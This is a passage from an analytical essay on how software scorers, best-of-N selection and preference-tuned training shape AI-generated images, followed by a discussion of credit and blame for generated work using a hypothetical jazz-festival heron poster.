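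Other tools accept more than text. A reader's comment under Masley's essay lists several methods: changing one region of a picture at a time, setting how far the model may depart from what is already there, giving the image model Ideogram 4.0 a box for each element, and painting in the program Krita while a plug-in redraws the result. On a grid of 32 × 32 squares, there are 528 ways to place a box's left and right edges and 528 ways to place its top and bottom. That makes 278,784 possible boxes, or about 18 bits, so drawing a single box can provide more information than choosing from 2,496 pictures. A sketch can provide even more. A line of a hundred short strokes, each in one of eight directions, carries up to 300 bits, though a smooth line carries far fewer because each stroke mostly continues in the direction of the last.

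These are all upper limits, and they assume that the tool follows the user's instructions. If the user sketches the heron's neck and the model follows the line, the user has decided the tilt in the same sense as a painter would. Cao warns that a system may instead respond to corrections erratically and keep returning to its default style. A user who asks twenty times for flat 1950s colour and gets a glossy photograph each time has not decided the colour.

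## What happens when software chooses among the outputs

A user who doesn't want to compare a hundred generated herons can have a software scorer rate them and take the one with the highest score. Developers built the scorer using people's judgments, so one might say that those people's taste picked the heron. How much anyone's taste affects the choice depends on how a developer turns ratings into scores, and on what happens when software applies the same scoring repeatedly.

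### From ratings to a score

When raters compare outputs two at a time, a program usually fits the scores to their answers with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives it as

P(A beats B) = logistic(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

where r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two outputs. Only the difference matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means that A should win 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. The program calculates how probable the current scores make the answers that raters actually gave, and adjusts the scores to make those answers more probable. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the output itself, so it can also score a heron that no rater has seen.

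Suppose that each of the 10,000 raters compared a flat-coloured poster with a glossy one, and 6,000 preferred flat colour. The best-fitting difference in scores is ln(6,000/4,000), or 0.4055. If one of the 6,000 had voted the other way, it would be 0.4050, and the predicted win rate for flat colour would fall from 60 percent to 59.99 percent. That could change which heron wins only if the top two were practically tied. A vote on an unusual picture that few other people judged can matter more. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how individual comparisons affect a reward model, but it measures the effect on a chosen set of test examples, so a rater's estimated influence can change with the test set.

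Raters also disagree, and the fitting combines their preferences by a rule that most of them don't know. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the fitting ranks options by Borda count, a voting method that here scores each option by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option.

In a hypothetical example, raters compare three pictures of a heron, one comic, one solemn and one glossy. Forty-five percent like the comic heron best and the solemn one least, 45 percent have the opposite order, and both groups put the glossy heron in the middle. The remaining 10 percent like the glossy heron best and split evenly on the other two. The glossy heron then wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each rival, while the comic and solemn herons each win an average of 47.5 percent. The scorer ranks the glossy heron first, although 90 percent of raters prefer another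 picture. A similar effect may lie behind the drift towards photographic realism that replaced the Elsa Beskow style. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the link to Borda holds exactly only in an idealised setting, because a real reward model sees a small sample of comparisons and has to generalise from it.

A score also doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models score two answers about as far apart when raters disagree as when they agree, even when trained on every rater's label. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers to open-ended requests. Reward models matched the average human rating less closely on the answers that divided raters most. Taste matters most in those cases, since people don't need it to reject an obvious error, such as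 a picture of a heron with three legs.

### The scorer behind Stable Diffusion's training pictures

The best-documented software for scoring pictures is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the predictor and traces it back to its makers. Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, built it by himself. LAION used it to filter the pictures that Stability AI used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann fitted the predictor to ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, rather than to comparisons, and took the ratings from three sources.

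| Source | Pictures | Who gave the ratings | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photo contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

A contest member who gave a photograph 9 instead of 5 raised its average by 4/210, or about 0.02 points, and that photograph was one of more than 400,000 pictures. One person's influence was therefore diluted about as much as in the example with 10,000 raters. Individual raters had more influence on the scores of the generated pictures, because most of those pictures had a single rating, and the 50 busiest volunteers supplied 87.4 percent of all the ratings, an average of nearly 2 percent each. The documentation for that dataset warns that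 its raters' taste leans towards fantasy and the "nerdy", and it is entirely possible that a few people's liking for such pictures influenced the scorer.

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, the usual threshold for a high-quality picture. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or Greek and Roman collections. On the website WikiArt, 208 of the 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, known for his views of French streets, passed the threshold, but only 1 of 762 Picassos and none of 4,968 abstract paintings did. A filter set at 6.5 would also remove more than 99 percent of the site's illustrations, so it would probably reject most flat-coloured travel posters. In LAION's own collection, pictures whose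 captions mention women passed more often than chance would predict, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often.

These audits compare whole collections, so they can't show exactly what in a picture led to its score. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of this predictor and three reward models for images, notes that earlier audits had not separated the effects of subject and composition within a single picture. The museum's low-scoring departments hold mostly three-dimensional objects, and Taylor and colleagues think the predictor's bias towards flat, figurative pictures explains part of the gap.

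That bias is easier to trace than any rater's vote. About 60 percent of the training pictures were photographs from one contest site. The contest voters disagreed most about unconventional pictures, but Schuhmann used each picture's average score, which discards the disagreement. He chose the predictor's simple design "just from visual inspection" and decided how to combine the three sources by his "subjective taste". He also asked for volunteers to improve on the predictor. By January 2026, LAION had not released a successor, and researchers were still using the predictor to select training data and grade generated pictures.

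### How far picking the best of N moves the result

Best-of-N has simple mathematics. Let F(s) be the share of the model's possible pictures that score s or less. A picture x with score s wins if the other N − 1 pictures all score lower, which happens with probability F(s)<sup>N−1</sup>, and x could be any of the N draws. If the model alone produces x with density p(x), the chosen picture has density

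p<sub>N</sub>(x) = N · F(s)<sup>N−1</sup> · p(x),

a result that appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). With N = 100, a heron at the very top of the scorer's range becomes 100 times as likely, and one at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely. A heron with a middling score becomes about 10<sup>28</sup> times less likely, so nobody will ever see it. Only the top 4.5 percent of herons gain at all. With N = 4, the top 37 percent gain.

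The usual measure of the total shift is the average logarithm of the factor N · F(s)<sup>N−1</sup> over the pictures that win. Writing u for F(s), which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the model's own pictures, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gets

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> N u<sup>N−1</sup> ln(N u<sup>N−1</sup>) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

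The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Picking the best of four gives a shift of 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, and the best of a hundred gives 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. Choosing by hand among a hundred can add at most 6.6 bits, and it adds that much only if the chosen picture becomes a hundred times as likely. The best of a hundred heron pictures is usually slightly worse than the best one the model could make.

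This formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers long used it as if it were exact. For example, if a model can produce only two outputs, each half the time, selection can at most turn an even chance into a certainty, which is 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as the software makes more draws. If δ is the probability of the model's likeliest output, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. An image model practically never makes the same picture twice, so the 5.2 bits for the herons are close to exact as long as the scorer gives no two pictures the same score.

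Beirami and colleagues also showed that when software picks the highest-scoring of N outputs, the same scorer will rank that choice above a fresh output at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 80 percent for four herons and 99 percent for a hundred. Most of the gain comes from the first few outputs, which is one reason developers like the method.

When a person picks a picture, the bits come from that person at that moment. A scorer's parameters fixed how it would rank any pictures before the heron was generated, so no person contributes anything during the ranking. If one scorer picked posters for a thousand towns, the same preferences would decide every choice, whereas a thousand people would each make their own.

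Best-of-N also exaggerates small preferences, because it uses only the order of the scores and not the gaps between them. Suppose that the raters' 55-to-45 preference for glossy herons leads the scorer to rank every glossy heron above every comic or solemn one, and that one in ten of the model's herons is glossy. The winner will be glossy 34 percent of the time when the software chooses from four pictures, and 99.997 percent when it chooses from a hundred.

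### Selection that feeds back into the model

Developers can also build the selection into the model. The usual method tunes the model to raise its average score from a reward model, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each output x by e<sup>r(x)/β</sup>, where r(x) is the output's score, and rescales. A user who asks the tuned model for a single heron therefore gets one that already reflects the scorer, with no visible choice. Meta used best-of-N outputs as training examples for Llama 2, which has a similar effect.

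Something similar can happen without any reward model. Midjourney shows four pictures for a prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the pictures that users had enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from their choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what follows if developers repeat this: generate, select, retrain on the selected pictures, and generate again. They assume that people choose among K pictures according to Bradley and Terry's rule, so that a picture's chance of selection is proportional to e<sup>r</sup>. When K is large, each round gives

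p<sub>t+1</sub>(x) = p<sub>t</sub>(x) · e<sup>r(x)</sup> / (average of e<sup>r</sup> under p<sub>t</sub>).

Doing this for t rounds is equivalent to reward-model tuning with β = 1/t, although nobody in the loop ever wrote down a score.

Suppose one style scores 0.69 higher than another, which doubles its odds in each round. If the two styles start out equally common, the favoured one has a 67 percent share after one round, 80 percent after two and 97 percent after five. A style that starts at 1 percent is in the majority after seven rounds. The shift is slower when people choose among fewer pictures. With four pictures, the first round raises the favoured style's share from 50 to 63 percent.

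Ferbach and colleagues proved that when the developer retrains only on selected pictures, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring pictures the original model could make. Those pictures keep their original proportions to one another, so the variety among them survives. The proof assumes that the scores stay fixed and that each new model copies its training data perfectly.

The researchers tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 pictures and the selection step kept 2,500. When the score was the probability that another program assigned to "aeroplane", the output collapsed into aeroplanes. In a second run, the score was that program's confidence in whatever class it recognised. Although this score did not target any particular class, the class sizes grew more and more uneven, presumably because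 the program recognises some classes more easily than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training mixture, the classes stayed roughly even and the average score still rose.

Their theory shows that the drift is limited when enough real data stay in the mixture. If a tenth of the training data is pictures that people chose from sets of four and the rest is fixed, the model never moves more than 0.41 nats from the fixed data, no matter how many rounds pass. Picking the best of four once causes a larger shift.

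The protection depends on honest selection and stable tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the aeroplane result and then let an attacker corrupt some of the selections, after which a limited amount of real data no longer kept the model stable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models people whose preferences change with the pictures they see, and warns of drifting preferences and shrinking variety. If preferences change this way, even a scorer fitted to fresh human ratings would partly reflect earlier models.

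### Are outputs converging?

Ferbach and colleagues support their account of the loop with theory and small experiments. Evidence about the models people use comes mostly from text. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers from each model to each request, and had a program rate how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and in a smaller group of answers, time was a weaver.

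Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested these claims on 15 newer models and on part of the original data. The river was common, appearing in 80.5 percent of the new answers and 90.2 percent of the older ones. But the weaver appeared in only 3.3 percent of the older ones, among many other rare images such as thieves, glaciers and candles.

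Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally low. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if they express different ideas. Pairs like this had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, so two different ideas, such as a river and a thief, can count as convergence. In Jiang and colleagues' data, answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which leaves a smaller but real effect.

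Nobody has shown that people would do better, and writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The cause is also unknown. Jiang and colleagues list the training data, later tuning, memorised text and contamination by other models' output as candidates, but they did not test which is responsible. The measurements are therefore consistent with the theory of repeated selection but do not confirm it. For pictures, the computer scientist Goree argues in *Is There a Human-Centered AI Art?* that aesthetic scorers are partly responsible for the polished look of AI art, since developers use them to filter training pictures. The audit of LAION's predictor makes this plausible, but I know of no experiment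 in which a developer trained the same model with and without the filter and compared how the pictures looked.

Users can still make a model repeat its most common idea less often by asking for something unusual. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor from a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery", or told the model to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The request had to come from a person or from a service's hidden instructions.

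### Cameras, artists and agents

Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, built a camera app with no shutter button. Once a second, the app takes a photograph, scores it, and saves it if the score is above a threshold. The user points the phone and picks one of four scorers. The simplest measures how sharp the edges in the picture are, and the others range from a formula built on hand-picked features to neural networks. A line on the screen shows how the score changes. Phones already make many of the decisions in taking a photograph, but people still expect to control when the camera takes a picture. The researchers removed the button because losing that control makes it hard to ignore which pictures the scorer rates highly.

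Goree describes the app as "completely annoying" to use. Participants tried to work out why it took some pictures and not others. They felt that the app was working when they could see a rule behind a scorer's choices, and it seemed random when they couldn't. A participant who has worked out the rule can look for scenes that will trigger it and regain some control. The photographer whose film other people edited at least decided when to press the shutter, whereas a person using the app decides only where to stand and which way to face, and the app takes a picture when the score passes a threshold.

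Botto, a project that Mario Klingemann started in 2021, is the best-known attempt to automate an artist. It generates text prompts, which began as random words, and feeds them to image models. A scorer called the taste model picks 350 pictures a week for people to vote on. Fortune (2023) reported that it chose from 4,000 to 8,000 pictures, while Botto's own description puts the number at 1,050. Voters see two pictures side by side and put points on the one they prefer. The top fifteen go into a 24-hour run-off, and the winner goes to auction. The votes train both the prompt generator and the taste model, so if a picture of a flower is popular one week, Botto makes more flower pictures the next.

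Botto's voters therefore make the final choice collectively. The pool holds 1,050 pictures at a time, so choosing one adds at most about 10 bits of information, shared among all the voters. People earn voting points by holding the project's digital tokens or certain of its artworks, and those with more tokens have more say. The votes may not reflect taste alone. Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that voters face a conflict between what they like and what they expect to sell, and the taste model learns from the votes without distinguishing these motives.

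Klingemann's own decisions are easier to identify. At the *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event* in 2022, he explained that he had the taste model mix its likely favourites with pictures unlike anything the voters had seen, so that Botto would not become repetitive or just try to please. This deliberately counteracts the feedback loop that Ferbach and colleagues describe. Sleek's *Inside the BottoDAO* calls him the project's "artistic and ethical guardian". According to Weiss (2026), the collective is still running, and its art has sold for millions.

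Before AI agents were common, *Automating Generative Deep Learning for Artistic Purposes* (Berns, Broad and colleagues, 2021) set out which steps an artist could hand over to software one at a time, including sorting through outputs, which artists had done by hand. An agent can now take on several of these steps together. Suppose the festival committee asks one for "a poster for our jazz festival". It might write twenty prompts, generate five pictures from each, discard the low-scoring ones, rewrite the prompts and try again, then send one file. In that case, the software would also have chosen the poster's subjects, the heron and the double bass.

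Agents that write code can filter their attempts by running tests, and agents that look for proofs can use a program that checks every step. These filters only pass or reject an attempt, so the mathematics is closer to Beirami and colleagues' two-output model than to the hundred herons. If 1 percent of attempts pass, a hundred attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and five hundred give 99 percent. But the selection can never add more than log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.6 bits, because it only restricts the output to the passing 1 percent. Those bits come from the standard in the test. Choosing a program that sorts a list correctly doesn't require taste, so nobody's taste is missing from the choice.

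### Is choosing the scorer an act of taste?

A critic who asked why the heron's neck tilts left could trace the choice through the scorer's parameters to the 10,000 raters without finding anyone who wanted the tilt.

Some people's decisions still affect which outputs the software chooses. Somebody decided to give each picture a single number, to hire certain raters, and to average out their disagreements, and somebody set the threshold and the value of N. Schuhmann's decision to start from a photography contest had a larger effect than any one contest voter did. If he had started from a collection of travel posters instead, his predictor would very likely give high scores to different pictures, and everything that developers have filtered with it would be different too.

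The main objection is that choosing the scorer is itself an act of taste. If a magazine publisher hires an art director who loves flat colour, the publisher has chosen flat colour, even without seeing any covers in advance. By the same reasoning, a committee that picks a scorer has chosen the herons the scorer selects.

I think the objection is right in some cases. An artist could rate 5,000 pictures alone, fit a scorer to those ratings, and use it to search through a million outputs. The scorer would depend entirely on that artist's ratings, so it would carry the artist's taste much as AARON's rules carried Cohen's. A person can also express taste with a scorer that somebody else built, provided they know what it tends to pick. With Goree's camera, participants could read a sense of taste in some scorers and not in others. A user who had watched a scorer favour flat colour for a week, and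 chose it for that reason, would be making an aesthetic decision.

Most people don't use scorers that way. Taylor and colleagues found that researchers treat LAION's predictor as a general measure of quality, though it is more accurately described as a measure of photorealism. A developer who adopts it as a standard filter hasn't expressed a personal taste for Cortès over Picasso. A user who leaves a service's ranking switched on has usually made even less of a choice.

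Even a well-informed choice of scorer settles only what kind of picture to favor. Picking one of four scorers adds at most 2 bits, and the committee does it once. If the scorer then picks the best of a hundred pictures for each of a thousand posters, those selections add up to about 5,200 bits, nearly all of which come from what was already in the scorer. The publisher's decision to hire the art director may matter more to the magazine than any cover, but the publisher doesn't get the credit for how each cover looks, because the art director chose it and can explain why. Behind the scorer are only the 10,000 raters, who never met, never saw the heron, and mostly wouldn't have agreed about it. If the committee instead runs all four scorers on the same hundred herons and looks at the four winners before deciding, it is choosing the heron itself from a list of four.

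## Credit and blame when no one person decided the result

Suppose the heron poster is up around town when residents notice a small waiter in the background, drawn as a demeaning caricature of a kind that some 1950s travel posters used. The user's prompt did not mention a waiter. A scorer ranked the picture first out of a hundred, and the festival committee approved it after glancing at it on a phone. People who dislike the heron's neck don't need to know who chose it, but residents offended by the waiter want someone to answer for the caricature.

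### Many hands

In a 1980 article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Blaming only the person at the top excuses subordinates who knew what they were doing, and blaming everybody equally is unfair to those who could not have changed anything. Thompson preferred to judge officials one at a time, holding each responsible for a result they helped cause or failed to prevent, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion.

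In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, using examples such as the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She described three other obstacles to holding people accountable for software. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. Blaming the computer is especially tempting with generated images, because the computer seems to have drawn them.

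Thompson's test works fairly well on the waiter. The designers who drew such caricatures in the 1950s may deserve blame for their own posters, but they could not have known about this one. The 10,000 raters never saw it. The company's staff knew, or should have known, that old advertising contains demeaning drawings, so they share the blame if they never tested the model for them. Ignorance doesn't excuse the committee, because its members could have seen the caricature by looking at the poster.

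*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) argues that someone who helped cause a failure is responsible for it only if they also had a relevant duty. In its hypothetical example, an AI model writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment program, and a developer approves the change without reading it closely. The program crashes, and a student cannot enrol. Who produced the faulty line, who should have caught it, and who must get the student enrolled are separate questions, and "we co-created it" answers none of them. In the poster example, the model produced the waiter, but the committee had the duty to check the poster and now has the duty to take it down.

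Blame can also go to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. In the case of the poster, that might be the volunteer who typed the prompt, since the volunteer's name is on the account and nobody in town knows who built the model.

### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, somebody is to blame, but the blame is hard to divide. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is to blame for what a machine does, because people are responsible only if they know enough about the machine and have enough control over it. A manufacturer can describe how an ordinary machine will behave, and an operator who ignores the description takes on the responsibility. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could predict.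 Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Neither the programmers nor the commanding officer chose the target, and the programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires somebody to answer for such deaths.

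The waiter is not a full responsibility gap, because the committee could have seen him. A harm that nobody is to blame for is a gap only if somebody would have been to blame had a person done the machine's part. Suppose the heron's pose happens to match the badge of a foreign militia, and a refugee family in the town recognises it. The committee had no reason to know the badge, and the company could not have checked for every emblem in the world. But if a human illustrator had drawn the same pose by chance, most people would call it an unlucky coincidence and blame nobody, so this case is not a gap either.

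The waiter partly meets that condition. If an illustrator drew him, the illustrator would be to blame for the drawing and the committee for putting it up. If a model drew him instead, the committee would be just as much to blame, but nobody would be to blame for the drawing.

In a 2021 article on responsibility gaps, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be lacking: blame, the ability to explain what happened, answering to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. Even if the committee accepts the blame, apologises in the local paper and promises to look harder next year, it still can't tell the residents why there is a waiter in the picture.

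### Replies to the gap

One reply traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may not be in control when they crash, but they are to blame because they chose to drink and drive. A developer likewise chooses to release a model whose individual outputs it cannot predict.

A developer can often predict the total very well, too. Suppose one picture in 10,000 contains a demeaning caricature. A user who generates a hundred pictures has about a 1 percent chance of getting one and may reasonably not consider the possibility. A company whose service makes 10 million pictures a day should expect a thousand of them. So Matthias's argument applies to this particular waiter, whom the company could not have foreseen, but it could have foreseen that its service would produce many like him.

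Manuel Vargas objected to tracing in 2005 because people often could not have foreseen, when they made the earlier choice, what it would lead to. The company could foresee that some picture would hurt somebody, but hardly that a heron would remind a family of a militia. Foreseeing some harm doesn't make a release wrong, just as it doesn't make selling cars wrong. Whether the release was wrong depends on what the company did about the risk, such as testing the model on old advertising styles and fixing the problems it found.

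Another reply is that groups can be responsible. Suppose the committee will approve a poster only if it is both respectful and original. Its three members judge the heron as follows.

| Member | Respectful? | Original? | Put it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Faye | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions separately, the poster passes both two to one and goes up, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. Eli and Faye can each say they were against it, and Dora can say she judged honestly. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue from cases with this structure that a group with settled decision procedures can be an agent in its own right, and can be responsible for a decision even when its members have good excuses.

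That fits the committee and the company. It doesn't fit the raters or the people whose pictures trained the model, who never met, could not decide anything together and could not change their conduct in response to a complaint. It also doesn't fit the whole chain, from the illustrators to the printer. Holding a group responsible should not excuse its members. Dora may still owe the residents an apology for thinking the waiter respectful.

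The legal philosopher John Danaher suggested in 2022 that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Whoever decides will wrong somebody and may carry the guilt for years, so it can help to let a machine make some of these decisions. This argument hardly applies to the committee, which could easily have put up a poster without a caricature. A weaker version applies to the militia badge, where a new poster and a kind word to the family would do more good than searching for a culprit. But if a gap excuses people, they have a reason to create one. A committee that wanted to insult its neighbours could let the software do it and pretend the insult was unintended.

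### Blame for the bad and no praise for the good

Most writing on responsibility gaps is about harm. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) point out that there can also be a gap for good results, and that it works differently. They argue that people can be to blame for harm they cause recklessly or negligently, even if they did not intend it, but deserve credit for something good only if they put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. Producing text with a language model often requires none of these. A user who publishes a false article without checking it can therefore be to blame for the harm, while one who publishes a useful article deserves less credit than a person who wrote it unaided.

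If this is right, workplaces will produce many good results for which no worker can claim credit. Danaher and Sven Nyholm call these "achievement gaps". Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues add in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024) that people would have a reason to hide their use of AI, or to avoid it, because they would get less credit without being protected from blame.

In the poster's case, the user deserves some credit for thinking of a heron with a double bass, but little for the composition. If the user sent the file after seeing the waiter, or without looking at the image, the fact that a model drew the waiter is no defence.

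But the argument seems to compare two different acts. The careless user is to blame for failing to check the text, while the lucky user gets no credit for writing it. The asymmetry between blame and credit shrinks if both judgments are about checking. Someone who reads a generated article closely, throws out three bad drafts and corrects two errors deserves credit for that work, as a newspaper editor does.

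Luck further complicates credit and blame. Suppose two people each publish a generated article after skimming it, and one article helps its readers while the other misleads them. If only conduct matters, both publishers deserve mild blame for carelessness, even the one whose article helped, and neither deserves credit for the result. People who think results also matter can blame the publisher of the misleading article more, but they then need a reason not to give the other publisher credit for good luck.

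This asymmetry between credit and blame is not new. A politician who reads out a ghostwriter's speech must answer for its falsehoods and earns little credit for its prose. That credit belongs to the speechwriter, who may get a job out of the speech. Now almost anyone can have a ghostwriter, and the credit the user doesn't earn no longer obviously belongs to somebody else.

The premise about blame shows that using a model does not remove blame, but not that the amount of blame stays the same. A person who writes a lie is normally more to blame than one who misses a model's error, even if their articles are identical.

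### Several creators or none

If the user earns little credit for the heron, either others deserve the rest or nobody does. Defenders of a collective-centred account of creation think others do. They find it misleading to ask who *the* creator of a generated work is, since many people contributed to it, and their account lets the model itself count as a contributor. They think credit should depend on the nature and importance of each contribution, which they judge by several criteria.

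| Criterion | What it measures | How it applies to the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and non-redundancy | How different the result would be without the contribution | High for all the travel posters together, almost nothing for any one of them |
| Control | How precisely and reliably the contributor could steer the result | Low for a user who wrote fourteen words and took the scorer's pick |
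| Originality | Whether the contribution was new and the contributor's own | Highest for the user's idea of a heron playing the double bass |
| Time and effort | The contributor's share of the work | Mostly the designers' and programmers', though none of them worked on this poster |
| Leadership | Steering towards a result one has in mind | Some from the user, none from the model, which has no intentions |
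| Independence | Working without detailed guidance | Limited for the model, although no person set its parameters by hand |
| Directness | How closely the contribution led to this particular work | High for the user and the model, low for the designers and programmers |

Every criterion is a matter of degree, and none is essential or sufficient alone. The less direct a contribution is, the less the other criteria count, so programmers usually don't count as co-creators, even though the poster could not exist without them. A user who types "heron" and accepts whatever appears may have a weaker claim than the model. An artist who sketches the bird, fixes its pose and repaints the background has a strong claim, and the model is closer to a tool.

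The account also helps explain why a living illustrator might object when users ask for pictures in her style. Her work took years, and those pictures would look quite different without it, so she has some claim to recognition or at least to being asked. Someone who posted holiday photographs of a heron has almost no such claim.

Some of the criteria are hard to apply. Relevance depends on what would have happened without a contribution, which means that Ana and Ben, whose heron photographs were interchangeable, each score zero. Defenders of the account also treat control as a fixed total, so that the model controls whatever the user doesn't. But they define control as the power to reliably produce a particular result, and neither the user nor the model had that power over the tilt of the heron's neck, which would have changed with different starting noise. The account has no formula for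 weighing the criteria against each other. Two critics could score the poster identically and still disagree about who created it, although they would know where they disagreed.

Ginsburg and Budiardjo, by contrast, allow that a work may have no author, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues agree that this happens when human input falls below a significant level. This view differs most from the collective account when there are many small contributions. If fifty people each supplied a fiftieth of what went into a picture, each would get a little credit under the collective account. On the authorless view, the picture would have no author, because each contribution is too small and they cannot be added together.

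Defenders of the collective account reply that if the user had sent the same fourteen words to a friend who could draw, the friend would deserve credit for the sketch, so it seems arbitrary to give the model none for doing much the same thing. But the friend would have had reasons for the long neck, or could at least have thought about it when asked and changed it, and Cao makes such reasons the test of authorship. A result can also be lovely without anyone deserving credit for it, as with the spiral of a shell.

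Sharing blame with the model is riskier than sharing credit with it. If the model gets a third of the blame for the waiter, nobody answers for that third, because a model can't apologise, pay for new posters or feel ashamed. The authorless view avoids this problem because someone can be responsible for something nobody wrote, as a committee is for an unsigned notice on its own board.

The authorless view also has a drawback, since calling the heron nobody's work can hide the illustrator whose style the user asked for. The simplest way to avoid this is to distinguish contributors from authors. The person posting the heron could name the model, the user and any artist mentioned in the prompt without claiming that any of them wrote or drew it, much as a film's credits list the caterers.

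### How people divide credit for a picture

Several experiments have tested how people assign credit and blame. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, examined the case of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold and publicized as an algorithm's creation. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read a story about a similar work. In the story, thousands of people upload photographs to a website. Timmy, a technologist, writes the software. Alice, an artist, uses it to add a ghost to a news photograph. Casey, a curator, picks one of the results and takes it to auction. The picture then either sells for $400,000 or results in a $400,000 fine for violating copyright.

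In the first study, 127 people rated each party's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7 and answered four questions about whether the software felt, planned or anticipated anything. Participants who rated the software above the median for humanlikeness gave it an average of 4.75 for responsibility, and the others gave it 3.03. Those who saw it as more humanlike also rated the technologist and the uploaders as more responsible than the others did, and the artist about the same.

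The second study used 320 people and two versions of the story. In one, the software was ImageBrush, a tool that carried out Alice's commands. In the other, it was SARA, a network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from Alice. People who read about SARA held Alice less responsible and the software and Timmy more responsible. They also gave Alice less of the award or fine and Timmy more. If the two groups were the same size, Alice's share fell by about 0.4 standard deviations for responsibility and 0.6 for money, which are modest to medium effects. Across both versions, people ranked the artist first, then the curator, the technologist and the uploaders.

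The study is often useful as a warning that describing a machine as creative can reduce the credit a person gets, but its stories differed in more than wording. Readers of the ImageBrush story learned that the artist plans the artwork, while readers of the SARA story learned that the software does. If Alice did less, it is reasonable to give her less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the humanlike language from the effect of what the software was described as doing.

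The first study does not have that problem, since everyone read the same account of the software, but it shows only a correlation. Klenk offers a possible explanation, arguing that generated work invites people to experience it as if an agent had made it, even if they do not believe there is one.

### How people divide credit and blame for a text

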